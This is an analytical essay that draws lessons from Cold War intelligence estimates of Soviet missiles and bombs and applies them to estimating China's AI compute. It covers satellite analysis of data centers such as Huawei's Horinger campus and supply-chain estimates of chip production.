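# Judging a Rival State's Frontier AI Program: What Cold War Intelligence Errors Teach

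## What Cold War estimates got wrong, and what an AI estimate must say

An intelligence estimate is a reasoned judgment about something a rival has not disclosed, stated with its uncertainty. Governments have long made such estimates about foreign armies, weapons and economies. In the 2020s officials and private researchers, many of them American, began making them about artificial intelligence too, chiefly China's. They estimate how many AI chips China has, how good its best systems are, and how far it trails the United States. These estimates bear on trade restrictions, defense budgets, and how much time American companies and regulators think they have for caution.

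American agencies did similar work for four decades during the Cold War, judging Soviet military technology from outside a closed country. Enough of their papers are now public that historians can compare the old figures with what the Soviet Union actually had. From late 1950, the most authoritative of these papers was the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a joint judgment of the intelligence agencies on one question, with dissents in footnotes. Estimators attached to the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) drafted each NIE, and the intelligence staffs of the State Department, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force argued over the draft.

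### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another, and in October it launched the first satellite, Sputnik. Nothing could stop an ICBM in flight, and a few hundred might wreck the air bases that held the United States' retaliatory bombers. Until 1961 many American officials, officers and politicians believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in ICBMs or soon would be. They called this the missile gap, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, US intelligence agencies judged in December 1957 that the Soviet Union could have as many as 500 ICBMs by the middle of 1961.

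What happened next is easiest to follow by comparing successive estimates for a single date, mid-1961. The agencies counted launchers because a missile is no threat without a pad, fueling equipment and a crew.

| Date of estimate | CIA or joint figure | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | about 140 | 185 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "a few" | at least 120 |
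| September 1961 (strength in that month) | 10–25 | no dissent | about 50 (for mid-1961) |

The range of 140 to 200 comes from the National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (NIE 11-8-59, published in 1960). The CIA had not yet identified any ICBM sites in the field, so instead of counting launchers, its analysts estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could build and how many Soviet planners would want. The low end of the range represented the output of one factory and the high end the output of two, according to the CIA history reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. The analysts based their estimate of what Soviet planners would want on the number of missiles needed to cripple the bases of the Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force. All the agencies agreed that more than 200 was unlikely.

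Six months later the agencies agreed on very little. In the spring of 1960 an interagency group had reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. An analyst at the National Security Agency recalled in *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* that this contradicted the standing estimate, which had 35 launchers ready by the middle of that year. But American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and there might be sites in the rest. In the National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, of August 1960, the agencies conceded that they lacked the direct evidence to judge the program's scale. They relied instead on Soviet strategic ideas and manufacturing habits, and on a sense of the program's pace. They then outlined three hypothetical programs, and each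 agency chose the one it believed or a position between two of them. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the resulting figures for mid-1961 as 150 for the CIA, 50 for the Army and Navy, and 200 for the Air Force.

The Army's intelligence chief attached an objection that deserved more attention than it got. He wrote that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that colleagues who rejected it as insufficient would overestimate. He was right, although his own service's estimate of 50 was still far too high.

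In August 1960, a satellite from the secret Corona program returned more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights of the U-2 spy plane. The pictures were coarse, but breadth mattered more than detail because the analysts had to establish that launchers were absent, which required wide coverage of the places where they might be. By September 1961, the analysts judged that they had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be deployed.

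Installations at the test ranges closely resembled the sites in the field, so photo interpreters knew what to look for. The ranges also yielded evidence that two new missiles had begun flight tests in early 1961, which changed how analysts interpreted what they knew about the old one. The missile of 1957 was enormous and could not hold its super-cold fuel for long. If Soviet engineers were hurrying to replace it, perhaps the army had never fielded it in large numbers. General Charles Cabell, acting head of the CIA, drew that conclusion in *Current Status of Soviet and Satellite Military Forces*, a memorandum for the President in early September 1961. He said that Soviet leaders could have deployed many more first-generation missiles but had chosen to deploy few, and he called the June figure of 50 to 100 "probably too high."

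There was also a human source, Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence. He met American and British officers in April 1961 and told them that the ICBM force barely existed and that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was bluffing. His word alone would not have settled the argument, but it agreed with the other evidence.

The National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), issued two weeks after Cabell's memorandum, gave a range of 10 to 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented with a figure of about 50, arguing that the first missile had come too early and tested too well for the Soviets to have held it back. Later analysis put the true number in the field at four, or about ten with the launchers at the test site. The estimate included those test launchers, so its low figure was right.

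The same document put Soviet medium-range launchers, which could reach Europe but not the United States, at 250 to 300, essentially the same as in June. The agencies were now more confident in that figure because they had firmly identified some 50 fixed sites with about 200 launch pads in the western Soviet Union. The new evidence had cut the ICBM estimate by about four fifths, but anyone who concluded from this that the agencies inflated everything would have badly misjudged the medium-range force.

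### How the corrected forecast fared

In September 1961 the agencies also forecast the number of Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1963, which was harder than counting existing ones. They expected 75 to 125, while the Air Force expected about 250. The National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) put the force at 105 to 120 launchers on October 1, 1963. Because the force was growing, the fairer comparison is with the agencies' figure for mid-1963, 90 to 95. The CIA's later figure is 91. All of these fall within the range the agencies forecast, and the Air Force's forecast was more than two and a half times either mid-1963 figure.

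The 1961 forecast was accurate partly by luck. Its high end allowed for twelve launch complexes under way by the end of that year. By 1963 the agencies had found eighteen, all begun before December 1961. But construction was interrupted in the summer and fall of 1962, probably for technical reasons, and this held the total down. The forecasters had not foreseen the interruption. They had underestimated the number of complexes and overestimated the pace of building, and the two errors roughly cancelled.

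They underestimated the medium-range missile force, which they expected to level off at 350 to 450 launchers in 1962 or 1963. By October 1963 they had identified about 675 launch positions, and Garthoff gives the eventual peak as 709.

### Errors in the other direction

The first Soviet atomic bomb is a reason to distrust low estimates of a rival's progress, just as the better-remembered missile gap is a reason to distrust high ones. In July 1948 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent President Truman an *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. He wrote that it was "remotely possible" the Soviets would finish a bomb by mid-1950, but that the most probable date was mid-1953. CIA analysts repeated those dates on August 24, 1949, five days before the Soviets exploded their bomb. A CIA paper of September 20 still gave the 1953 date (Burr 2009), although American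 aircraft had already collected radioactive debris from the explosion. Truman announced the Soviet test three days later.

The analysts' 1946 estimate had been closer to the truth, although they had almost no evidence when they guessed that the Soviet Union would have a bomb sometime between 1950 and 1953. Steury (2005) observes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that further analysis made the forecast more precise but less accurate. The analysts correctly believed that the Soviet Union was short of high-grade uranium ore, and they also believed that Western restrictions on exporting the relevant equipment were working. They based their timeline on the American project, although the Soviets had spies inside it and knew that a bomb could be made to work, which the Americans had not known at first.

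Evidence against this view reached the analysts in time. A chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was shipping 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which chemists can use to extract uranium metal from ore. The United States produced 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year in total. The analysts calculated that the Bitterfeld shipments could support up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and in June 1947 they noted that this seemed to point to two large plutonium reactors. They set the finding aside because the known Soviet ore reserves could not feed such reactors. Their reserve figures came from prewar geological surveys, and they had no direct evidence of the deposits that the Soviets were by then mining in the Urals.

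The other large underestimate, of the ICBM buildup in the later 1960s, came from the same agencies that had lived through the missile gap. The 1963 National Intelligence Estimate forecast 400 to 700 launchers by mid-1969, but there were 858. The next year's estimate gave the same range for mid-1970, when there were 1,371. Even the Air Force's forecast of 600 to 900 was far too low. Garthoff finds the same fault in nearly every year's estimate through the decade. By then the agencies could see most of what existed by satellite, and their figures for the current year and the next were generally good. Their longer-range forecasts were too low because they assumed that Soviet leaders wanted a satisfactory deterrent and would stop building once they had one.

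Garthoff's list of smaller errors also includes both overestimates and underestimates. In the 1950s the agencies overestimated Soviet submarines, aircraft carriers and all-weather fighters, and underestimated medium bombers and military spending. They underestimated Soviet military manpower early in the decade and overestimated it late in the decade. Garthoff finds one pattern in that period. The agencies tended to overestimate bombers and missiles that could reach the United States and to underestimate those meant for Europe and Asia. He blames mirror-imaging, the habit of filling gaps in the evidence by assuming that the rival thinks as one's own side would. American planners cared most about the intercontinental balance, so American estimators expected Soviet planners to do the same. The pattern did not hold in the late 1960s, when the agencies underestimated Soviet ICBMs.

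Nobody has an overall score that shows whether the agencies tended to overestimate or underestimate rivals. The CIA's *Accuracy of Intel Estimates* explains that its author once tried to compile one but gave up because he would have had to check at least 25,000 separate judgments in some 1,200 to 1,500 estimates, written over nearly twenty years. Readers therefore have no standard correction to apply. Some Cold War cases would support halving every alarming figure about a rival, or doubling every reassuring one, but just as many would not.

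### Five kinds of error

The mistakes do sort into kinds, and the kinds are more use than an average would be.

In a counting error, the analyst misses some of the physical things being counted, counts some twice or takes a sample for the whole. In July 1955 American attachés watched 28 Bison bombers fly past at a Moscow air show, and Air Force intelligence inferred that about twice as many existed. CIA economists later read the tail numbers in photographs of Bisons. In Fred Kaplan's account, which Bird and Bird reprint, they noticed that the last digits ran only from 0 to 4. The factory was building planes in batches of five, while the Air Force had assumed batches of ten.

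Conversion errors occur at the next step, when analysts turn a count of one thing into a claim about another. The Air Force had estimated the floor space of the Bison factory fairly well. It then assumed two shifts of workers, steadily rising efficiency and, before long, a second factory, and so projected about 500 bombers. Garthoff reports that the highest projections reached 700 or 800. The Soviets never fielded more than 150, plus 50 equipped as tankers. The uranium analysts of 1948 made the same kind of mistake when they converted tons of known ore into a date for a bomb, but they underestimated the Soviet program.

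In an error of intent, the estimator assumes the rival's purpose and derives a number from it. In 1960 the agencies assumed that Soviet planners wanted to threaten the American bomber bases, so their estimate included hundreds of launchers that did not exist. In 1965 they assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only a deterrent, and left out hundreds of launchers that were soon built. The American alarm over Soviet cybernetics in the 1960s was also an error of intent, because it mistook stated ambitions in computing for achievements.

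Deception errors occur when a rival deliberately makes its program look stronger or weaker than it is. Khrushchev wanted to appear to have many missiles, while Stalin wanted to keep his bomb project secret, partly so that the United States would have no reason to speed up its own.

Finally, self-interest distorts an estimate when an estimator or a source gains from the size of the figure they supply. The Air Force's budget stood to grow with the Soviet threat, and its figures were at or near the top of the range in every missile gap estimate.

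The missile gap estimate contained all five errors. Satellite imagery corrected the missile count and exposed Soviet bluffing, but within two years US agencies were underestimating the next buildup because of their assumptions about Moscow's intent.

### What an estimate of AI is about

A modern AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters. During training, computers adjust these numbers over weeks or months until the model performs well. Running the finished model, for users or for research, is called inference. Training and inference both need compute, or processing power, which comes from specialized chips that operators install by the thousand in data centers. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given date. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access to it, while others publish it as an open-weight model that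 anyone can download, run and test.

American and allied export controls limit which chips and chip-making tools companies may sell to China. They rest on the idea that a country with fewer or weaker chips will build weaker models, or build them later. American analysts reasoned similarly about uranium in 1948. The parallel is a good reason to test each link between the restricted material and the finished product, though it doesn't show that the reasoning is wrong today.

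The question "How far behind is China in AI?" can mean at least five things, and an estimate is of little use until its author says which one it addresses.

The most concrete question is how many chips a country has, and of what quality. This is the nearest thing to counting launchers, and it can mislead in the same way because the total depends on what is counted. In 1961 the answer for Soviet ICBMs could be four or about ten, depending on whether one counted the test range, and the February 1960 estimate gave one figure for missiles in inventory and a lower one for missiles on launchers. An analyst counting chips must choose among those that factories have made, those that have reached the country, and those that are installed and running.

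Another question concerns the best model the rival has released, which outsiders can test themselves by downloading it or paying for access. Cold War analysts had nothing like this: at the height of the missile gap, no American had seen a Soviet ICBM, and the CIA's scientists inferred its size and weight from radar and other sensor data collected during test flights.

Estimating the rival's best unreleased model is a separate problem. A laboratory may hold back a finished model for months for safety testing, for commercial reasons or because the state has asked it to. The developer then decides how large the gap is between the models outsiders can test and the best one it has. In 1960 and 1961, outsiders could observe flight tests of the Soviets' next missiles before the missiles were ready for use, but a model in training gives off no such signal.

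Military use is a separate question, because a country can have excellent models that its armed forces hardly use, or mediocre ones that they use to great effect. Benchmark scores and chip counts don't show what a general staff has bought, connected to its weapons and learned to trust.

The last question, and the one policymakers most want answered, is where the rival's capability will be in two or five years. The agencies' worst misses of the 1960s were on questions like this. They are hard partly because the rival may not have decided its plans yet. In the September 1961 National Intelligence Estimate, the drafters declined to give any figure for Soviet ICBMs beyond mid-1963 because they had not finished reviewing their new evidence and thought there was a good chance that the Soviet leaders themselves had not decided.

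## Counting AI data centers from satellite images

Large data centers are the easiest part of China's AI program to photograph. They don't move, they take a year or two to build, and they give off so much heat that most of their cooling machinery has to be outdoors. Satellite images don't show the chips, so an analyst has to estimate electricity use from the machinery outside, then estimate the number of chips from the electricity use. Either estimate can be wrong.

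Epoch AI's *Methodology* is the fullest public account of how to count AI data centers from satellite images. Epoch AI, a research group, has now applied the method to about a hundred sites. Its most instructive Chinese case is a campus that Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, is building at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia.

### Finding the site

Epoch AI usually starts its search with company announcements, news reports, social media and existing databases, then uses satellite images to locate the sites its analysts have read about. If they know only the county, they scan free, low-resolution images for newly cleared land and then look at higher-resolution ones. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they recognized the buildings because they had already identified an Amazon data center in Indiana.

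Three features together set an AI data center apart from a warehouse or factory: banks of cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators along the building, and an electrical substation. In China the substation often sits inside a plain rectangular building, which makes it harder to spot.

The Horinger site was public knowledge. China Daily's *Huawei cloud data center starts up in Hohhot* (2023) reported its groundbreaking ceremony on October 8, 2023, and gave its area as 398 hectares. Xinhua's *Prairie wind propels green computing power development in north China* (2026) identifies Inner Mongolia as one of eight national computing hubs under a policy of moving computing work inland. The Chinese government has in effect published a list of the areas likely to have large data centers, and the CIA's photo interpreters never had such a list for missiles.

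### Judging whether a building is running

A finished building may stand empty for months, so the analyst needs signs of activity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* records and dates such signs for each building. It gives compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. (Nvidia is the leading American designer of AI chips.) IT power is the electricity the computers draw, excluding cooling.

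| Date | Buildings running | Compute (H100e) | IT power | Grounds for adding the newest building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 19,000 | 42 MW | finished exterior, moving fans |
| May 2026 | 1, 4 | 41,000 | 87 MW | finished exterior, moving fans, parked cars |
| August 2026 | 1, 4, 5 | 81,000 | 170 MW | finished exterior, moving fans |
| December 2026 (projected) | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 104,000 | 216 MW | official completion filing, plus three months |
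| February 2028 (projected) | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 141,000 | 351 MW | construction under way, earlier building times |

The first three dates are when the satellite images were taken. Epoch AI had only seven sharp images of the campus by late August 2026, so the first row means Building 1 was running by June 2025 and may have started weeks earlier.

Moving fans are the best clue. A satellite camera records each color at a slightly different instant, so a turning blade appears as a colored blur while fixed objects stay sharp. But engineers also run the fans when they test a new building, and a turning fan doesn't show how many chips it is cooling. Building 5 accounts for about 40,000 of the 81,000 H100e, so about half the current figure depends on the judgment that this building had gone into service, based on blurred fans and a tidy exterior in August.

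Vapor is harder to read because its visibility depends on the weather. Cooling towers shed heat by evaporating water, and in cold air the vapor condenses into a visible plume. On a warm, dry day, a tower at full load may show no plume. The image of March 5, 2026 was useful because it showed two buildings in the same weather, with vapor above some of Building 1's towers and none above Building 4. A crane also still stood over Building 4, and Epoch AI did not count the building until May.

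Idle chillers, the refrigeration machines that cool a data center when the outside air is too warm to do so, are even weaker evidence of an empty building in this part of China. Hohhot's average temperature is 7 °C, and data centers there can rely on natural cooling for more than 200 days a year, according to Inner Mongolia News (2026). A data center may therefore be running in January with its chillers off.

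Parked cars are the weakest clue. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, they show only that staff are probably on site. The cars could also belong to electricians fitting out an empty hall.

Official documents can fill the gaps between satellite images. A local government announced that Building 2 had passed a "completion acceptance filing" around September 23, 2026. Epoch AI took this to mean that the structure was finished, since the August imagery showed little ongoing work, and allowed three more months for installing servers. Building 1 had taken about that long. It was structurally complete in an image from late February 2025 and running by June 11.

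Companies' own announcements deserve less trust. The Federation of American Scientists compared statements by Khazna, which is building a large data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, with dated images of the site. Khazna announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows that workers had not finished the foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures." The planned opening had also slipped, from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for a first phase.

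### From cooling towers to chips

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, and the cooling equipment has to be big enough to carry that heat away. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. The estimate of power is then simple:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

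The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site listed the towers' water flow at 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to almost exactly the same capacity.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) first had to decide which buildings to count. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Those in the North zone have few or no cooling towers. They probably hold ordinary computers, since modern AI servers can draw more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average and so need more cooling. An estimate based on the number of buildings rather than cooling towers would probably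 have counted ordinary cloud storage as AI capacity. The four finished buildings in the West and South zones have enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

Not all of that capacity is in use, so Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, about 76 percent. For the four buildings this gives 217 MW, which matches the 216 MW in the record. The occupancy rate is the least certain number in the calculation, because it covers many kinds of data center across a whole district, and Huawei may fill its AI halls faster or slower than its neighbors do. The current figure of 81,000 H100e would be about 107,000 if the three running buildings were full and 53,000 if they were half full.

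The next step is to get from power to chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (rated power of one chip × overhead for the rest of the equipment)

For servers that don't use Nvidia chips, Epoch AI sets the combined overhead at 1.74, to cover memory, networking, ordinary processors and other equipment. The formula also depends on the type of chip, which the satellite image doesn't show. Huawei owns the Horinger site and makes its own chips, which narrows the possibilities. Cottier and Bye used estimates of which chips Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They concluded that the first building held both the Ascend 910C and the older 910B, and that the later ones held only the 910C. That comes to about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or roughly 1.5 kilowatts of IT power per chip.

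The last step is to convert the chip count to H100e. Based on Huawei's disclosures, a 910C equals about 0.76 of an H100, so 105,000 of them equal about 80,000 H100e, and the older chips bring the total to 81,000. As a check, Cottier and Bye compared their count with Huawei's estimated sales. Their count would mean Horinger received 11 percent of all 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026, which is plausible for a flagship site. This check can rule out an absurd estimate, but one twice or half as large would also have passed.

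Manufacturers' specifications imply that the cooling model's estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of two, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right, and where it had another figure for comparison, the model's predictions were 77 to 118 percent of that figure. But Epoch AI had tuned the model on those same figures, so the close fit is not an independent test. It more cautiously concludes that a power estimate will be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time.

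Misidentifying the equipment distorts the estimate more than mismeasuring it. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model returned 1.5 gigawatts. They caught the mistake because no building of that size could use so much power. If the mistake had only doubled the estimate, they might have missed it and entered the wrong figure in the database.

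After combining the uncertainties at Horinger, Cottier and Bye get a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, so the top is nearly four times the bottom. When the US agencies cut their ICBM estimate in September 1961, the top of their range was two and a half times the bottom. The agencies had much poorer photographs, but they were directly counting what they wanted to know about.

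### Projecting the next building

In August 2026, Building 6 was the only new building under construction. Epoch AI projects that it will add 37,000 H100e, and a simple calculation gives nearly the same figure. The building can reportedly hold 100,000 AI chips, so at 76 percent occupancy it would hold 76,000. Based on the opening date, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will install its Ascend 950DT, which has roughly half the peak speed of an H100. That makes the total about 38,000 H100e.

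Almost none of this estimate comes from the satellite image, which shows a construction site. The chip count comes from a report, the chip model is a guess based on Huawei's schedule, and the occupancy rate is for the district as a whole. The opening date of February 2028 is the average of two estimates, one based on earlier buildings on the campus and the other on a similar building at Huawei's site in Wuhu. The Air Force made its mistake about the Bison bomber at the same step, when it estimated a factory's future output from its floor space. Epoch AI at least publishes each of its assumptions, so a reader can replace any of them.

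The choice of chip affects the compute forecast. On this measure a 950DT counts for less than the older 910C, and in the projection the site's power grows by 63 percent but its compute by only 36 percent. An analyst who scaled compute with power would have forecast 169,000 H100e instead of 141,000.

Official plans for the site are far larger. At the groundbreaking, China Daily reported a planned capacity of more than a million servers, and another report said the campus would grow to as many as 50 buildings. Nearly three years later, the AI zones had three running buildings, one awaiting its servers and one under construction, and work on Building 3 had not begun. The million may include ordinary servers, so it can't be compared directly with a count of AI chips, but the plan would still have been a very poor estimate of what Huawei would have by 2026. A count of what exists is a better starting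 point for a forecast. The CIA (1961) made this point in an annex to its June estimate, saying that analysts could project many Soviet weapons from a "reasonably firm current base" but had great difficulty establishing one for missiles.

### Horinger and the largest American site

In November 2026 Cottier and Bye compared Horinger with the world's largest AI data center by compute, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Horinger had about 7 percent as much compute. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the Memphis site had 1,112,000 H100e and 946 MW of IT power.

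That figure is much firmer than the one for Horinger. In a filing to securities regulators before it sold shares, SpaceX listed two clusters of 110,000 Nvidia chips each, then at least 220,000 more. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, 440,000 chips equal 1.1 million H100e. The cooling equipment and gas turbines in the satellite images are consistent with the power those chips would need. Huawei has published nothing comparable for Horinger.

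Horinger has 18 percent of Colossus 2's power but only 7 percent of its compute, because Nvidia's chips do about two and a half times as much work per megawatt as the weaker chips Huawei makes under American export controls. Horinger also shows that China can build and power large sites, but comparing megawatts alone would make the gap look less than half as wide. The ranking of American sites also depends on the measure. The largest by power, Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, is only third by compute in Epoch AI's overview.

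The 7 percent figure does not compare China's total compute with America's, and Horinger may not be China's largest site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a campus elsewhere in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 123,000 H100e, which would be 11 percent of Colossus 2. That estimate rests on weaker evidence. The analysts assume each building is running three months after its structure is finished, though they have not seen any fans running, and they only speculate that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, owns the chips. Because the owner is uncertain, the type of chip is too. The campus's 221 MW would run about 260,000 H100e if its chips were as efficient as those in Memphis.

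Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That national gap is about seven to one, compared with fourteen to one between the two sites. The largest site matters because a company can train a more capable model if it can use more chips in one place, but it is a poor guide to a country's total compute.

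A building's location also doesn't show who uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives this caution about its own data, because many of the systems it lists can be used remotely through cloud services. The fifth-largest site by power in Epoch AI's overview is in Johor, Malaysia, and an aerial photograph of it can't show whose models run there.

Any such comparison also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. Counted as half an H100 each, they would match the computing power of everything now running at Horinger. DeepSeek plans to use them to serve its models to users, not for training, and the schedule depends on how many chips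 Huawei can make.

### Sites that nobody has found

The photographic search for Soviet ICBMs is the closest precedent for counting AI data centers from satellite images. Photo interpreters learned from the test ranges what to look for in the field. Similarly, when a company builds many data centers to one design, analysts who have identified the first can recognize the rest. This method fails when the design is unfamiliar. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of chips. Analysts also often miss sites below 100 MW. With Huawei's chips, a site just under that size could hold more than half as much compute as Horinger.

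Epoch AI put its coverage on December 3, 2026 at 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. It got this figure by comparing the compute at the sites it had found with an estimate of all the AI chips sold. American intelligence agencies had no such total to check against in 1961. Their figure of more than half was a share of territory, and they could not say what share of the missiles that territory contained.

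But the 46 percent is for the whole world, and most of the sites on the list are American. Coverage of China is probably much lower. Epoch AI's estimates of smuggled chips imply that China had about two million H100e by the end of 2025, and Horinger and the VNET campus together account for only a tenth of that. Cottier and Bye searched broadly across China's major hubs and examined the top contenders closely, so they are unlikely to have missed a site as large as Colossus unless someone deliberately hid it, but they could have missed a great many ordinary sites.

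Some AI data centers may be outside the eight official hubs. Chinese companies planned 39 data centers with more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, neither of which is a hub, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. Local approval of a project is not evidence that the chips arrived, but it is a good reason to buy satellite images of the site.

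The analysts searching for missiles learned to distrust their list of likely places. Of the five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes in the September 1961 National Intelligence Estimate, three were in areas they had already suspected, but the other two, Yoshkar-Ola and Kostroma, were not. Many other suspected areas turned out to contain nothing. So analysts could not treat an unphotographed area as proof of a missile, as some had in 1960, or rule out missiles because photographs of all the suspected places showed none.

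The agencies dealt with this by explicitly allowing for sites they had missed. They set the top of their ICBM range high enough to include a few undetected complexes. They had identified about 50 medium-range sites in the western Soviet Union and were virtually certain of about 10 more, but they estimated 75 in all. They used the same reasoning in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–3–61* (1961) to estimate 350 to 400 air-defense missile sites, based on the pattern of deployment, how long the program had been running and the extent of their own coverage.

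Extrapolation of this kind works when the unseen sites resemble the seen ones, as they did for Soviet air-defense sites, which all had six launchers. Chinese data centers vary widely in size, and analysts have closely examined only the biggest, so extrapolating from those would greatly overstate the total. AI analysts have other checks, such as official statistics, though these can be ambiguous. Lian (2026), an article on the website of China's statistics bureau, put Hohhot's total computing power above 125,000 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations a second), 96 percent of it for AI. The article doesn't give the numerical precision, and chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The AI share could therefore equal about 61,000 H100e if the figure is for 8-bit operations, or about 121,000 if it is for 16-bit. Horinger, which Epoch AI estimated at 41,000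 H100e at the time, would be two thirds of the city's AI compute in the first case and one third in the second.

Electricity use is a better check because it is harder to misdefine. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) reports that internet data services in Ulanqab, where VNET has its campus, used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, an average draw of about 920 MW. With typical allowances for cooling and idle time, the VNET campus would account for between 160 and 265 MW of that. The rest, well over 600 MW, goes to other data centers, some full of AI chips and others used to store photographs and run websites. The city had attracted 84 data center projects by the end of 2025, and an analyst who could afford the satellite images could start sorting them by counting cooling towers.

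## Counting chips that are made, smuggled or rented

Analysts can also count AI chips before they reach a data center. Only a few companies make the chips and the special memory they use, and an operator that hides a building still has to get its chips from somewhere. CIA analysts used this method in February 1960 to estimate missile numbers from factory output. A supply chain count includes chips at small and hidden sites that satellite analysts miss, but it also includes chips sitting in warehouses.

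Chinese companies get AI compute by buying chips made in China, importing foreign chips legally, buying smuggled ones, and renting chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates each source separately, for a total of 2.8 million H100e. The evidence is good for legal imports, which appear in company filings, but very poor for rentals.

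### Chips made in China

Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the Chinese-made compute in ChinaTalk's count. Its 650,000 Ascend 910Cs equal 500,000 H100e. Alibaba's chip unit comes next, but its chips are much slower, and about 470,000 of them equal only 70,000 H100e.

In its study of Huawei's chip roadmap, Epoch AI uses the company's memory supply to estimate its chip output. An AI chip combines logic, which does the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the logic that feed it data. Chinese factories have made little HBM so far, and export controls limit what Huawei can buy abroad. Huawei can therefore finish only as many top-end chips as it has HBM for.

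Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million chips for 2026 and divides them by type of memory. Half of them, 750,000, are a version of the new Ascend 950 that Huawei designed around slower, more plentiful memory. Another 430,000 are older 910Cs that use foreign HBM Huawei stockpiled by the end of 2024 or smuggled in during 2025. About 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and the last 80,000 use smuggled HBM. Counting each 950 as half an H100 and each 910C as 0.76 gives a total of about 860,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's own figure of 880,000.

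Nvidia will sell an estimated 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100s in computing power. That is four times as many chips as Huawei, and each is nearly seven times as fast on average, so Huawei's output of compute is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. The gap between the United States and China in installed compute, rather than one year's production, is much smaller, about seven to one, partly because China has many Nvidia chips.

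The stockpile of foreign memory should run out in 2026, so Epoch AI also estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. The gap then has two parts:

Nvidia's compute ÷ Huawei's compute = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of compute per gigabyte of HBM

For 2026 the ratios are 73 and 2.7, which multiply to a gap of nearly 200 to one. For 2028 they are 11 and 9, a gap of about 100 to one. The first ratio falls sharply because Chinese memory makers are expanding fast, while the second rises because Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. In 2028 Huawei would make around a million H100e, and Nvidia nearly a hundred million.

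CIA analysts made a very similar argument about uranium ore in 1948 and were wrong because they did not know about new mines. Epoch AI tests its argument against the possibility of a hidden source. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Huawei would therefore be far behind Nvidia even if the estimate of its memory supply were badly wrong. But an error that large would undermine a judgment that China lacks the chips for a particular project, which is the kind of judgment analysts made about the Soviet bomb.

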